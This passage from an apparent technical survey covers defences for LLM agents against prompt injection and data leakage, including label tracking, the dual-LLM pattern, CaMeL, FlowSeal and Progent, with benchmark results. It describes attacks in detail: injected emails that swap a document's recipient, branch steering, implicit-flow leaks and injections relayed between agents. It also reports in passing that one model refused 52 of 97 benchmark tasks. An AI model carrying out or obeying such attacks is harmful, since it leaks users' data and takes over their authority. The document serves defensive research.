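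The difficulty is that *n* inputs give 2ⁿ possible sets to try. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a faster version groups inputs by label, but still needs 16 to 64 extra model calls for a typical set of four to six labels. The paper also points out that the method labels only the model's answer. It does not specify how labels should pass through tool calls or when to ask the user.

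The smaller label is more reliable if the system releases the answer generated without the memo, since that answer cannot contain anything copied from it. If the system releases the original answer because the two look alike, the label is only an estimate, since a small difference in wording could still reveal something about the memo.

### Masking what the next step does not need

RTBAS, the system that Zhong and colleagues built, predicts which passages matter and hides the restricted ones that don't. Before each step:

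1. A screener selects the passages in the history that the next step needs.
2. Code joins the labels of the selected passages into one label, L.
3. Code blanks out every passage whose label does not allow it to flow to L.
4. The model chooses its next tool call from what remains.
5. The policy engine compares L with the rule for that tool and asks the user if the call breaks the rule.
6. The tool's result gets the join of L and its own label.

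The third step protects against the screener's mistakes. If the screener overlooks the memo and L is public, code blanks out the memo, so the model cannot paraphrase it. The reply may be worse, but it does not leak the closure. If the screener selects the memo needlessly, the user gets an extra approval request. Zhong and colleagues conclude that screening errors cannot compromise security. That seems right for copied or paraphrased text. But the screener reads the whole history, so a secret could still affect which passages remain and what the agent does next.

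One screener prompts a second language model to identify which passages matter. The other uses attention, the set of weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it produces the next one. GPT-4o, which ran the agent, does not expose these weights, so a small open model processed the same text and a trained classifier interpreted its attention weights. The classifier was right on 81% of its test data.

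On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. It did not track the possible injection in one office test case because the text was written by the user and therefore labeled trusted. Under attack, task completion fell by less than 1% with the model judge and by 3% with the attention screener. Without attacks, it fell by 10% and 7.4%, respectively. Completion fell most on the Slack tasks, to 22% and 33%, because many of them require the agent to act on an untrusted web page. The test skipped every blocked call, so the agent would have completed more tasks if a user had approved some of those calls.

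Zhong and colleagues also wrote 37 tasks involving private data, such as booking a flight with a saved credit card. Asking about every call produced unnecessary requests in 11 tasks. The model judge reduced that number to three, and the attention screener reduced it to six. In four tasks, each screener also hid private data that the agent needed. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, both roughly doubled the running time and cost.

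### Putting a limit on missed influence

In a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, information moves between positions in the text only through attention. Xu and colleagues proved that if no chain of attention leads from a passage to the output, a small change to the passage cannot affect the output.

The amount of attention a model gives a passage cannot prove that the passage had no influence on the output. In practice, a model gives every passage at least a little attention, and even a passage that gets very little can determine the output. A model can also attend heavily to a passage without using it.

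Their tool, Sightline, instead sets a statistical limit on the average share of real influences it misses. It measures how strongly each part of the model attends to a passage, and a classifier trained on labelled examples converts these measurements into a score. Sightline then uses other labelled examples to choose a cutoff score that keeps misses within the chosen limit. With the limit at 1%, it removed 43.9–65.6% of the unnecessary labels across four models. RTBAS's attention method, which Xu and colleagues reimplemented with the same limit, removed 14.7–29.4%.

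In replayed AgentDojo runs by an agent based on the small model Qwen3-8B, with the limit set at 5%, Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels. With an added policy that blocked consequential calls influenced by untrusted data, none of the 34 attack calls got through.

The limit holds only if new calls resemble the ones used to set the cutoff. An attacker can write unusual text, and AgentDojo's attacks were not designed to evade Sightline. Errors also accumulate. If an agent passes data through ten steps and each has a 1% chance of losing the label, the chance of losing it somewhere could approach 10%.

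### Auditing the log afterwards

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces NeuroTaint, which examines an agent's log after a run. It can show that news of the Leeds closure reached the supplier, but it cannot stop the email. Its advantage is that it follows data through paraphrases, decisions and memory.

The tool records each tool call and memory operation in a graph. When the agent saves text, NeuroTaint stores the text's labels with it and restores them when a later session retrieves it. For each call to a sink, it then looks for signs that a source in the graph influenced the call:

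1. It searches the call for a unique marker that it had added to the source text.
2. It measures how many characters the source and the call share in the same order.
3. It converts both texts into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and compares them. This can detect a paraphrase.
4. It repeats the comparison on short pieces of the source, in case the relevant sentence is buried in a long page.
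5. If it finds no match, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call if the source had contained something neutral, such as "No relevant information found."

The last check can detect a source that changed what the agent did without contributing any text. It relies on a model's prediction, and the same model supplies the confidence score. It also replaces only one source at a time, so it could miss a secret that the agent had saved in two notes, where either note would be enough to produce the same email. Xu and colleagues proved that removing a single copy fails in this way whenever the copies are interchangeable.

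Cai and colleagues built a benchmark, TaintBench, with 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, data from a source reaches or influences a sink. They compared NeuroTaint with a baseline based on FIDES, the labelling system by Costa and colleagues:

| Scenarios | Number | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by FIDES baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
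| Reused in a later session or by another agent | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Influenced only the agent's decision | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| All scenarios with a flow | 200 | 187 | 108 |
| No flow, but source and output share a topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| All scenarios without a flow | 200 | 16 | 106 |

NeuroTaint thus found 93.5% of the flows, and 92.1% of its alarms were correct. For the baseline, these figures were 54.0% and 50.5%.

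The comparison probably understates what FIDES can do. The tracked loop labels every call the agent makes after reading untrusted data, so it should miss few flows within a session. The baseline flagged nothing in four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. Its many false alarms are less surprising because it treats any path from a source to a sink as a flow.

NeuroTaint's reported false alarm rate may also be too low. The tool wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in which the output merely shared a topic with the source. Cai and colleagues raised the similarity threshold from 0.60 to 0.95 for "safe-control" policies, which apparently cover scenarios without a data flow. An auditor would not know in advance which runs were safe. The two tools scored almost the same on two older benchmarks that label unsafe actions instead of data flows.

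An audit adds only about a quarter of a second per run, and a company could use it to find leaks and tighten its policies. But it depends on an accurate log, and Wang and colleagues surveyed agent systems and found few with any reported protection against log tampering.

### Comparing outgoing text with the secrets

A host can also check whether a message reveals a secret, without tracing what influenced the message. Shim, Karim and colleagues built FlowSeal to do this (*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, 2026). It defends against outsiders who use ordinary requests, rather than prompt injection, to persuade an agent to disclose data.

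They devised three such attacks. In their example, Jane's agent knows about Mark's mental health diagnosis, and his ex-wife Emily wants to find it out:

- Emily shares a page of joint notes and asks the agent to fill in its section.
- She shares a list of true and false entries about Mark and asks the agent to delete the wrong ones. The agent writes nothing confidential, but the entries it leaves are true.
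- She emails the agent to reply only "completed", while a separate shared page asks for the details.

The researchers first tested these attacks on an agent whose prompt told it to verify identities and obtain consent before sharing data. Under the three attacks, the agent leaked 52.2%, 75.6% and 43.8% of the sensitive items, respectively. It often did not recognize the task as a request for information and so did not start the consent procedure.

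With FlowSeal, a person registers each sensitive record with its owner and permitted readers, or software infers the owner and readers from existing access lists. Ordinary code then intercepts every call that writes or shares data. It allows calls to trusted recipients and blocks calls to blacklisted ones. For any other recipient, it sends a separate model the proposed text and the protected records that the recipient may not read. The model returns "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". It does not receive the conversation, so Emily's explanation of why the agent should share the data is less likely to mislead it.

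FlowSeal reduced the three leak rates to 0.5%, 2.3% and 2.2%. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks under FlowSeal, compared with 44.7% under the consent prompt. In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the deletion attack leaked no items under FlowSeal and 34.7% under another model-based checker, which could only advise the agent.

Much of this protection depends on the checker. When the researchers made it approve everything, the shared-notes attack leaked 24.9% of items. When they made it block everything, the agent completed none of the harmless tasks. Their formal proof has an exception for the checker's mistakes, and they report that paraphrases are the checker's main weakness. FlowSeal also made the agent less willing to share data even when it should. In a test where the owner would consent if asked, the agent shared 32.7% of the requested items, compared with 61.0–85.6%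 under four other defenses.

### Which methods would catch the Leeds email

The table applies each method to the supplier email. "Guarantee" here covers copied and paraphrased content, but not everything someone could infer from the agent's behavior.

| Method | Would it catch the email? | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | No | Finds only copied text |
| One label for the whole context | Yes, if the memory keeps labels | Guarantee, if the labels are correct |
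| Regeneration | Possibly, if the host adds labels to memory and a check on outgoing email | Guarantee only if the system releases the regenerated answer |
| RTBAS | Yes, if the memory keeps labels: it asks the user or hides the note | Guarantee, if the labels are correct |
| Sightline | Probably, if the memory keeps labels and a policy checks them | Limit on the average share of misses |
| NeuroTaint | Probably, but only after the agent has sent it | Estimate |
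| FlowSeal | Probably, if someone registered the memo and the checker recognizes the paraphrase | Guarantee that the check runs, but its verdict is an estimate |

Whether the memory keeps labels matters as much as the choice of method. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent with one tool that may send private messages and another that returns sent messages labelled as public. The agent could send the user a secret, read it back and then treat it as public. A memory that returned the Leeds note without its label would create the same problem. FlowSeal avoids this for registered records by assuming from the start that all of them may be present, whether or not the agent has read them in the current session.

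## Hiding untrusted data from the model that plans

If the model that makes an agent's decisions never reads a stranger's email, the host does not have to trace how that email influenced them. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting the work between two models for this reason. A planner model receives the user's request and chooses the tool calls, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, so an injection that takes it over cannot make it send or delete anything.

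Ordinary code, which Willison calls the controller, moves data between the two models in named variables. Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The planner requests the email, and the controller fetches it, stores it as VAR1 and returns only that name to the planner. The planner then requests a summary of VAR1 from the quarantined model. The controller replaces VAR1 with the email's text, stores the summary as VAR2 and signals to the planner that the summary is ready. Finally, the planner has the controller show VAR2 to the user.

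The summary must also stay hidden from the planner, because an injection could make the quarantined model copy the attacker's instructions into it. Willison allowed one exception, for outputs that code can check, such as a category from a fixed list. He called his proposal "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner would undo the protection.

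### Hiding only what would raise the label

Costa and colleagues combined this design with labels in FIDES, which hides a result only if adding it to the context would raise the context's label. The code checks each field separately, so the planner might see when an email arrived but receive variables in place of its subject and body. A variable's name indicates which tool and field it came from, so the planner knows what kind of data it holds. In their tests, FIDES hid only untrusted data and relied on policy checks to protect confidential data.

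When the planner uses a variable in a tool call, the program fills in the variable's contents and label before the policy engine checks the call. The decision to call a tool can then be trusted even if one of its arguments is not, unlike in the basic tracked loop. A developer can therefore require a trusted recipient for a message but allow an untrusted body.

The planner can use a variable's contents in two other ways. It can ask the quarantined model a question about them, and the answer goes into a new variable. That variable's label is the join of the context's label and the labels of all the variables in the question. The planner can also inspect the variable, which adds its contents to the context and raises the context's label.

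Inspecting a variable restricts the agent for the rest of the session, so Kolluri and colleagues make their agent first explain the need and list the calls it expects to make afterwards. If the agent inspects one variable without the user's endorsement, the program reveals all the others too, since hiding them no longer keeps the context trusted. Microsoft's agent software now includes a version of FIDES that hides untrusted results by default, according to the company's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026).

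Replacing text with variables still lets the planner see how many items there are. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to add Alice to the Slack channel with the fewest messages. The planner received variables instead of channel names and messages, but it could count the messages. It found an empty channel and passed the variable holding that channel's name to the tool that adds members. Anyone who can post in those channels can therefore influence which one Alice joins, even though the planner never reads their messages.

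### Three requests, call by call

Suppose every email is untrusted, and the agent may make a consequential call only from a trusted context. The user first asks the agent to forward the three latest emails to Sam in a chat message:

1. The planner calls the tool for reading emails, and the program stores the result as EMAILS.
2. The planner sends Sam a message with EMAILS as its body.

In the basic loop, the policy engine would block the second call because the model had read the emails. Here the engine allows the call. Neither model reads the planted text, so it cannot change what the agent does. Sam still receives that text, and so does any agent that reads Sam's messages.

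Next, the user asks for a summary of the emails instead:

1. The planner reads the emails into EMAILS.
2. It asks the quarantined model to summarize EMAILS, and the program stores the answer as SUMMARY.
3. It sends Sam a message with SUMMARY as its body.

The policy engine allows this too. An injection can now alter the summary, but it cannot change who receives it or add another call.

Finally, the user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in the latest email:

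1. The planner reads the email into EMAIL.
2. It cannot choose the next tool without knowing what is on the list, so it inspects EMAIL. The context becomes untrusted.
3. It requests the calls that the list requires, and the policy engine blocks each consequential one or asks the user to approve it.

The user could avoid these approvals by endorsing the email first. Either way, splitting the work between two models no longer helps, because the planner has to read the untrusted text to do what the user asked.

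Costa and colleagues call forwarding and summarizing data-independent tasks, because the planner can choose all the calls without seeing the data. To define this precisely, let T(d) be the set of all sequences of tool calls and final answers that would complete the task if the stored data were d. A task is data-independent if at least one sequence works for every d in the set D of possible data:

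⋂ T(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D.

A reference to EMAILS counts as the same argument whatever the emails contain. Carrying out the to-do list is a data-dependent task, because a list with a room to book requires different calls from one with a bill to pay.

Costa and colleagues classify 26 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as solvable with variables alone and another 51 as also needing the quarantined model. They classify the other 20 as data-dependent, and 16 of those are in the bank and Slack settings.

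Some kinds of work depend on untrusted data much more often. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) tested agents that fix software bugs from reports that strangers may have written. When nothing could pass from the quarantined model to the planner, the agent fixed none of the bugs, while an unprotected agent fixed 61.2%. The planner could read and change the code, but it had no description of the bug.

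Costa and colleagues also tested how well hiding data protects an agent without a policy engine. With policy checks off and GPT-4o as the model, 152 injections succeeded against the basic loop, 21 against the full version of FIDES, which hides untrusted data but can inspect it, and none against a version that hides the data and cannot inspect it. With policy checks on, none succeeded against any of the three. Hiding data therefore gives a firm guarantee only if the planner cannot inspect the data, or if the policy engine restricts what the planner may do after inspecting it.

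### Letting a limited answer through

For some data-dependent tasks, the planner needs to learn very little. Suppose the user asks the agent to check the three latest emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, to add the meeting to the calendar:

1. The planner reads the emails into EMAILS.
2. It asks the quarantined model whether EMAILS contains a meeting request and allows only yes or no. The program stores the reply as ANSWER.
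3. It inspects ANSWER.
4. If the answer is yes, it asks the quarantined model to extract the meeting's details into EVENT.
5. It creates a calendar event from EVENT.

The program can enforce the limit in the second step with constrained decoding, which stops a model from producing any token that does not fit the required format. An injection can still make the quarantined model give the wrong answer, but it cannot make that model write a sentence to the planner.

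An answer with *k* possible values carries at most log₂ *k* bits of information. That is one bit for yes or no and three bits for a choice among eight categories. An unrestricted string has no such bound. FIDES puts these output types in order of how much they can carry:

yes/no ⊑ fixed list ⊑ string.

Each label then consists of a security label and a type. A policy could allow a consequential call after the planner has inspected an untrusted yes/no answer, but not after it has inspected an untrusted string. Costa and colleagues argue that this limited form of endorsement is reasonable because a yes or no on its own is unlikely to deliver an injection. They left constrained answers out of their AgentDojo tests, so the results are not evidence for or against this argument.

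Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, did test it. They allowed only numbers, yes/no answers, choices from fixed lists and short arrays of these to reach the planner. They built three agents:

- A shopping agent's quarantined model gave each product review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supported the product and one for its relevance. The planner received the median scores.
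- A scheduling agent's quarantined model turned emails into a list of times chosen from fixed calendar slots.
- A bug-fixing agent's quarantined model turned a bug report into a category, file numbers and line numbers.

Injections succeeded 31.7%, 63.0% and 98.9% of the time against unprotected versions of these agents, and never against protected versions. But the attacks used fixed wording and tried to give the agent a new task. They did not try to mislead it with false scores or line numbers, which Jacob and colleagues considered a separate problem.

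A number also limits information only if its range is limited. An integer score from 0 to 10 carries at most about 3.5 bits, but an unrestricted integer can have any number of digits, and those digits can encode text. Jacob and colleagues limited the length of arrays to prevent encoded messages, but an unrestricted integer leaves a similar gap.

In Hu and colleagues' bug-fixing agent, the quarantined model could send the planner a free-text hint of up to 100 characters before each step, and another model checked the hint for injections. With 95 printable characters to choose from, a 100-character hint can carry about 657 bits. The agent fixed as many bugs as the unprotected one, but an attack designed for this system succeeded in 11 of 232 cases (4.7%). None of the 11 attacks succeeded again when rerun five times each, so chance probably played a part. In a smaller test, raising the limit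 from 50 to 200 characters helped the agent fix more bugs, but attacks also succeeded more often. This is consistent with shorter hints being safer, but it doesn't establish a safe length.

### What one bit can still do

Limiting the quarantined model to a yes/no answer makes it hard for an attacker to give the planner a new instruction, but it doesn't limit the damage from a wrong answer. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, the user asks the agent to reserve a hotel in Paris if its rating is above 4. The quarantined model reads the reviews and answers yes, and the planner makes the reservation. A planted review that changed the answer from no to yes would make the user pay for a bad hotel.

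An attacker can cause harm by forcing either answer to a yes-or-no question. Suppose an agent has to pay an invoice if it is genuine and otherwise report the supplier for fraud. Someone who forges an invoice wants a false yes, while a competitor who can add text to a real one wants a false no. Either attacker only has to control the one-bit answer that selects between the branches, both of which the planner wrote for legitimate purposes.

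The dual-model design fixes which calls can run, in what order and under what conditions, but untrusted data can still determine whether a condition holds. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues built a benchmark to test the problem in agents that operate websites and other software. Of the 74 attack setups that both an ordinary agent and a dual-model agent could run, 67 (90.5%) succeeded against the ordinary agent and 65 (87.8%) against the dual-model one.

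These rates do not measure how often such attacks would work in normal use, because the researchers designed every task so that the agent could reach a harmful outcome. Many of the attacks also changed a value or destination instead of choosing a branch. Attacks meant to add an action outside the plan succeeded in 89% of cases against the dual-model agent, though its design should prevent them. This may be because the plan includes clicks, and the same click can open a harmless tab or confirm a bank transfer, depending on the page.

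Zingrillo and colleagues' own system, COBRA, also lets untrusted data choose a branch, but it limits what each branch can do. Before the agent reads any untrusted content, the planner sets the sites, tools and values that each branch may use, and ordinary code enforces these limits. None of the benchmark's 199 attacks succeeded. This protection depends on the planner setting the right limits, which it did in 28 of the 30 cases that the researchers checked. COBRA also cannot verify that the answer used to choose a branch is true. If the user's permission depends on a fact that only untrusted text can establish, the planner is supposed to ask the user before it commits to a plan.

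Limiting a model's answer to a fixed set of options is much safer if every option is acceptable. In the bug-fixing agent by Jacob and colleagues, one model writes three repair plans without reading the bug report. Another model, which has read the report, returns only the number of the best plan. An attacker can influence that choice but cannot add a fourth plan. The attacker may still have influenced all three plans, because they start from the file and line numbers that the quarantined model took from the report.

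Repeated questions increase the total influence of the untrusted data. Twenty yes/no answers have 2²⁰ possible combinations, or about a million. FIDES's type labels do not record this, because the join of yes/no with yes/no is still yes/no, so a program would have to count the answers separately to limit the total. An attacker would struggle to spell out an instruction this way, since the planner chooses the questions and would not normally need to ask for text one letter at a time. A more realistic danger is an agent that makes many small decisions, such as screening 200 job applications with one yes/no question each, where every applicant can try to influence one answer.

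A yes-or-no answer can also leak a secret. Suppose the planner asks the quarantined model whether a supplier's invoice matches a confidential contract. Text planted in the invoice could make the answer depend on something else in the contract, such as whether the company has agreed to a higher price. If the agent pays the invoice or sends a query depending on the answer, the supplier can learn that fact from what the agent does.

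*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses computer-checked proofs to analyze 25 small example agents. In one called Tagged Branch, a one-bit answer determines the agent's next action and reveals a bit of a secret. The tracked loop guarantees explicit secrecy, which permits this leak because the leak is an implicit flow. The planner could avoid such leaks by never putting secrets and untrusted text in the same question, but then it could not compare the invoice with the contract.

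### The right call with the wrong content

Data-independent tasks avoid branch steering because their calls are the same whatever the data contains, but an attacker can still corrupt what goes into those calls. In the summary example, one of the three emails could contain an instruction for the quarantined model to return an empty summary or leave out a complaint. The planner would still send the result to Sam, and the policy engine would allow it because the decision to send it was trusted. In the meeting example, an injection could change the time or add the attacker to the list of participants. False data that contains no instruction, such as a wrong account number in an invoice, would also get through, even if the quarantined model extracted it perfectly.

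An attacker can also target the user through the text the agent displays. In an example from Willison's original proposal, a summary includes instructions for the user to paste a block of encoded text into a website to get a funny picture of a monkey. The encoded text contains the user's private data. The attack works without tools for the quarantined model because the user sends the data.

The most serious case is a corrupted value that determines who receives private data. Willison (2025) acknowledged this flaw in his design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after researchers at Google DeepMind identified it. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting, and says the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The planner has the quarantined model find both. If an attacker has added text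 to the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address as Bob's. The planner still calls the same tool, but the document goes to the attacker.

Requiring every argument to be trusted would stop this theft, but it would also stop the agent from sending any summary of an untrusted email. A rule that covers only the recipient would allow the summary to Sam, whom the user named. It would still block the message to Bob, even if nobody had tampered with the notes, because his address comes from an untrusted file. The user would then have to approve the address, or the host would need other evidence that it is Bob's. CaMeL, the system the Google DeepMind researchers built in response, records where each such value came from.

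## Attaching permissions to each value

When an agent sends Bob's document to an attacker, it uses the user's authority for someone else's purpose. Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the story of a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory that held its usage statistics and the computer's billing records. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and when one of them named the billing file, the compiler overwrote the records. The user had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions.

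The classical solution is a capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a resource and lets its holder use it in a specific way. The user would give the compiler a token for writing to a file instead of the file's name. Ordinary users would have no token for the billing records, so they could not direct the compiler's output there.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning". In CaMeL, a capability is a record attached to a value that lists where the value came from and who may read it. Ordinary code checks this record to decide whether the agent may use the value in a particular tool call. The record itself gives the agent no power, so it works more like a label than like one of Hardy's tokens.

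Some newer systems are closer to the classical meaning. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes one, TACIT, in which a programming language's type checker rejects code that would send classified data through a channel it has no authority to use. TACIT resisted all but one of 1,926 attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark.

### How CaMeL handles a request

CaMeL builds on the dual-model pattern, but its planner writes the whole plan at once. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the steps:

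1. The planner model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It has not read any emails, files or web pages.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. The interpreter attaches a record of sources and readers to each result. For a calendar event, the readers depend on the user and the invitees, and the description may count as trusted only if the user wrote it.
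4. If the program needs something from free text, such as an address, it calls the quarantined model, which returns the answer in a set format.
5. The interpreter tracks which values each new value depends on, so an address extracted from an email keeps the email's restrictions.
6. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a Python function that examines the arguments and their records. It returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

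AgentDojo's bank has a tool for changing the user's password, and CaMeL's policy allows a call to that tool only if the new password comes from a trusted source. When a call fails its check, the system can block it or ask the user to confirm, according to TechSpot.

Because the records are attached to individual values, reading a stranger's email restricts only what the program derives from it. A CaMeL agent could therefore thank Priya for the sales figures after reading Marco's email, which Alex's agent could not do in the earlier example. The planner would write the thank-you note itself, so neither email would restrict it.

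### The check that protects Bob's document

Suppose the user asks the agent to send Bob the project plan, and Bob's address is now in an email about their meeting. An attacker has sent another email claiming that the address has changed. The planner writes a program like this:

```
notes = search_email("meeting with Bob")
address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes)
document = open_file("Project plan")
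send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The false email deceives the quarantined model, which returns the attacker's address. The program then holds these values:

| Value | Sources | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| notes | Emails, including the attacker's | The user |
| address | The same emails, through the quarantined model | The user |
| document | The user's drive | The user, Bob and Carol |

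A policy could stop the last call by requiring a recipient from a trusted source, or by applying the permitted flow rule described earlier:

address ∈ readers(document).

The attacker's address fails either test, so the interpreter blocks the call or asks the user.

Permitted flow is better for this task because it would still allow Bob's real address, but only if the drive's list of readers is correct and already includes Bob. An injection could also replace Bob's address with that of Carol, another permitted reader. Permitted flow would allow that message, so Bob would not get his document, though nobody would learn anything they weren't entitled to.

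### What the test results measure

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives a secondhand figure of 67% for the tasks completed. Later tests with other models found lower rates when policies were on. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on Claude Haiku 4.5, and it completed 49 of the 97 tasks.

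Garby and colleagues tested how much of the protection comes from the policies. They ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with two models. Without policies, CaMeL completed 66.7% of the runs with GPT-5.2 and 70.8% with MiMo-v2.5. Adding policies lowered both figures to 37.5%, a large drop, though the samples are small.

In the runs with attacks, the attack succeeded in 5 of the 622 that finished without policies and in none of the 588 that finished with them. So the policies blocked very few attacks that the fixed program had not already stopped. This is partly because, in 97 of the benchmark's 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool call that would never appear in a program for the user's task. Such attacks fail with or without policies. The AgentDojo results therefore provide little evidence about attacks like the one on Bob's address, where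 the program already contains the call the attacker needs.

Two of the five successful attacks involved a request to read a file and follow its instructions. The planner wrote a loop that could carry out instructions for any tool, so whoever controlled the file could choose the tool calls. Writing the program in advance therefore offers little protection if the data determines which calls it makes.

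Garby and colleagues also explain the two injections that succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation. In one, the user asked the agent to pay whatever a document said, and the attacker had changed the document. In the other, the agent only quoted hotel reviews, but the benchmark's text matching counted this as a successful attack.

### Gaps in the tracking

The records protect data only if the interpreter updates them correctly. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter treated an untrusted value as trusted once a program had inserted it into a longer piece of text. They also found a subtler leak through branches that a program does not take. The following program illustrates it, with a secret bank balance:

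```
tmp = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(outsider, "rich!")
```

CaMeL would block an email sent directly inside the "if" statement that tests the balance. Here, if the balance is high, the program sets "tmp" to false and its record becomes secret. The program then skips the line that would change "rich", so the record for "rich" stays public. The program sends the email, which reveals that the balance is high.

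An outsider cannot simply have CaMeL run this program, because the planner writes the code from the user's request. The leak still matters if the planner writes such code by mistake, or if someone relies on the interpreter to contain an untrustworthy planner.

CaMeL also lets the planner try again when a program fails, and the interpreter does not track data through this retry loop. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts could reveal all of it. Tallam and Miller point out a similar problem with loops inside a program. If a secret number determines how many times the program contacts a website, the site's owner can learn the number by counting the visits. They suggest capping such loops or asking the user before the program runs them.

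### Checking the program before it runs

CaMeL discovers a forbidden call only when the program reaches it, perhaps after many other steps. CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues released in September 2026, examines the program first. It converts the program into a map of its possible paths and marks where each argument comes from. A model checker, software that searches every path for a violation, then tests rules such as:

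AG(call_send_direct_message ⇒ recipient_trusted).

AG means "at every point on every path", so the rule forbids the agent from ever sending a direct message to an untrusted recipient. If the checker finds a violation, CaMeLoT sends the planner a description of the path and prompts it to rewrite the program. For Bob's document, the checker would use a similar rule for email to reject the program before the agent read any messages. The planner might then take Bob's address from a trusted contact list instead.

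CaMeLoT could fully reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies on trusted data. It handles permitted readers less well, because the system often has to open a file to determine who may read it. CaMeL's own checks therefore continue while the program runs. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the two methods on the 97 tasks without attacks. In 22 tasks, the program did not do what the user wanted under either method. The methods agreed on 59 of the other 75, allowing 42 and blocking 17.

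Checking in advance also lets a system enforce rules about the order of actions. The researchers wrote seven rules for a security team's agent, such as requiring human approval before it disconnects a computer, and wrote one program to break each rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven programs, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers deliberately chose rules that CaMeL was not designed to express, so the comparison shows what CaMeLoT adds rather than which system is safer overall. CaMeLoT can also reject safe programs, because it ignores the conditions on branches and treats any source it cannot determine as untrusted.

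### Several agents, each running CaMeL

Companies often divide work among several agents, with one coordinating the others. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that running CaMeL on each agent does not necessarily protect the whole group. In their demonstration, a user asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a Slack message summarizing job applicants. A database agent retrieved the applicants' details, along with an attacker's instruction to email those details to an outside address.

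The coordinator's planner never read this text, but its program inserted the summary into a request to a third agent, which sends notifications. That agent treated the entire request as coming from its user, so its planner read the planted instruction and added a step to email the attacker. Each agent followed CaMeL's rules, but the text changed from untrusted data into a trusted request when it passed from one agent to the other.

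Multi-CaMeL divides each request into a message and a set of variables. The receiving planner reads only the message, and the interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's result, so data from tools has to travel in the variables, which keep their records.

To test this, the researchers split AgentDojo's tools among two to four agents and added a coordinator. They ran 949 attack cases per model in each setup, using fixed attack wording. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. The averages hide large differences between models. Task completion below comes from runs without attacks:

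| Model | Attacks succeeding without CaMeL | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL on each agent | Tasks completed with multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

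Fable 5's completion rates are low partly because it refused 52 of the 97 tasks. On the other 45, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so for that model the benchmark shows only how much the protection hurt its performance. But Peters-Gill and colleagues note that attackers who adapted their wording have succeeded against every frontier model in a large public competition.

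None of these tests used policies, so the results show the effect of fixing programs in advance and separating requests from data, but not of checking sources and readers. Policies would probably have reduced completion further.

### Rules for each tool instead of each value

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler system that checks each tool call against a list of rules, without tracking where values come from. A rule might allow the agent to read the 20 latest emails, or to send Slack messages only to Alice. The system blocks any call that no rule allows.

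A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. If A(P) is the set of calls that rules P allow, the system applies new rules P′ automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

meaning that the new rules allow nothing the old ones blocked. A solver, a program that settles such logical questions exactly, makes this comparison. Any expansion needs approval, which a person or a preset rule can give. On AgentDojo, only 6% of changes were expansions.

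Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. The agent still completed nearly as many tasks. GPT-4o ran the agent and wrote the rules, and the system automatically approved every expansion to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded.

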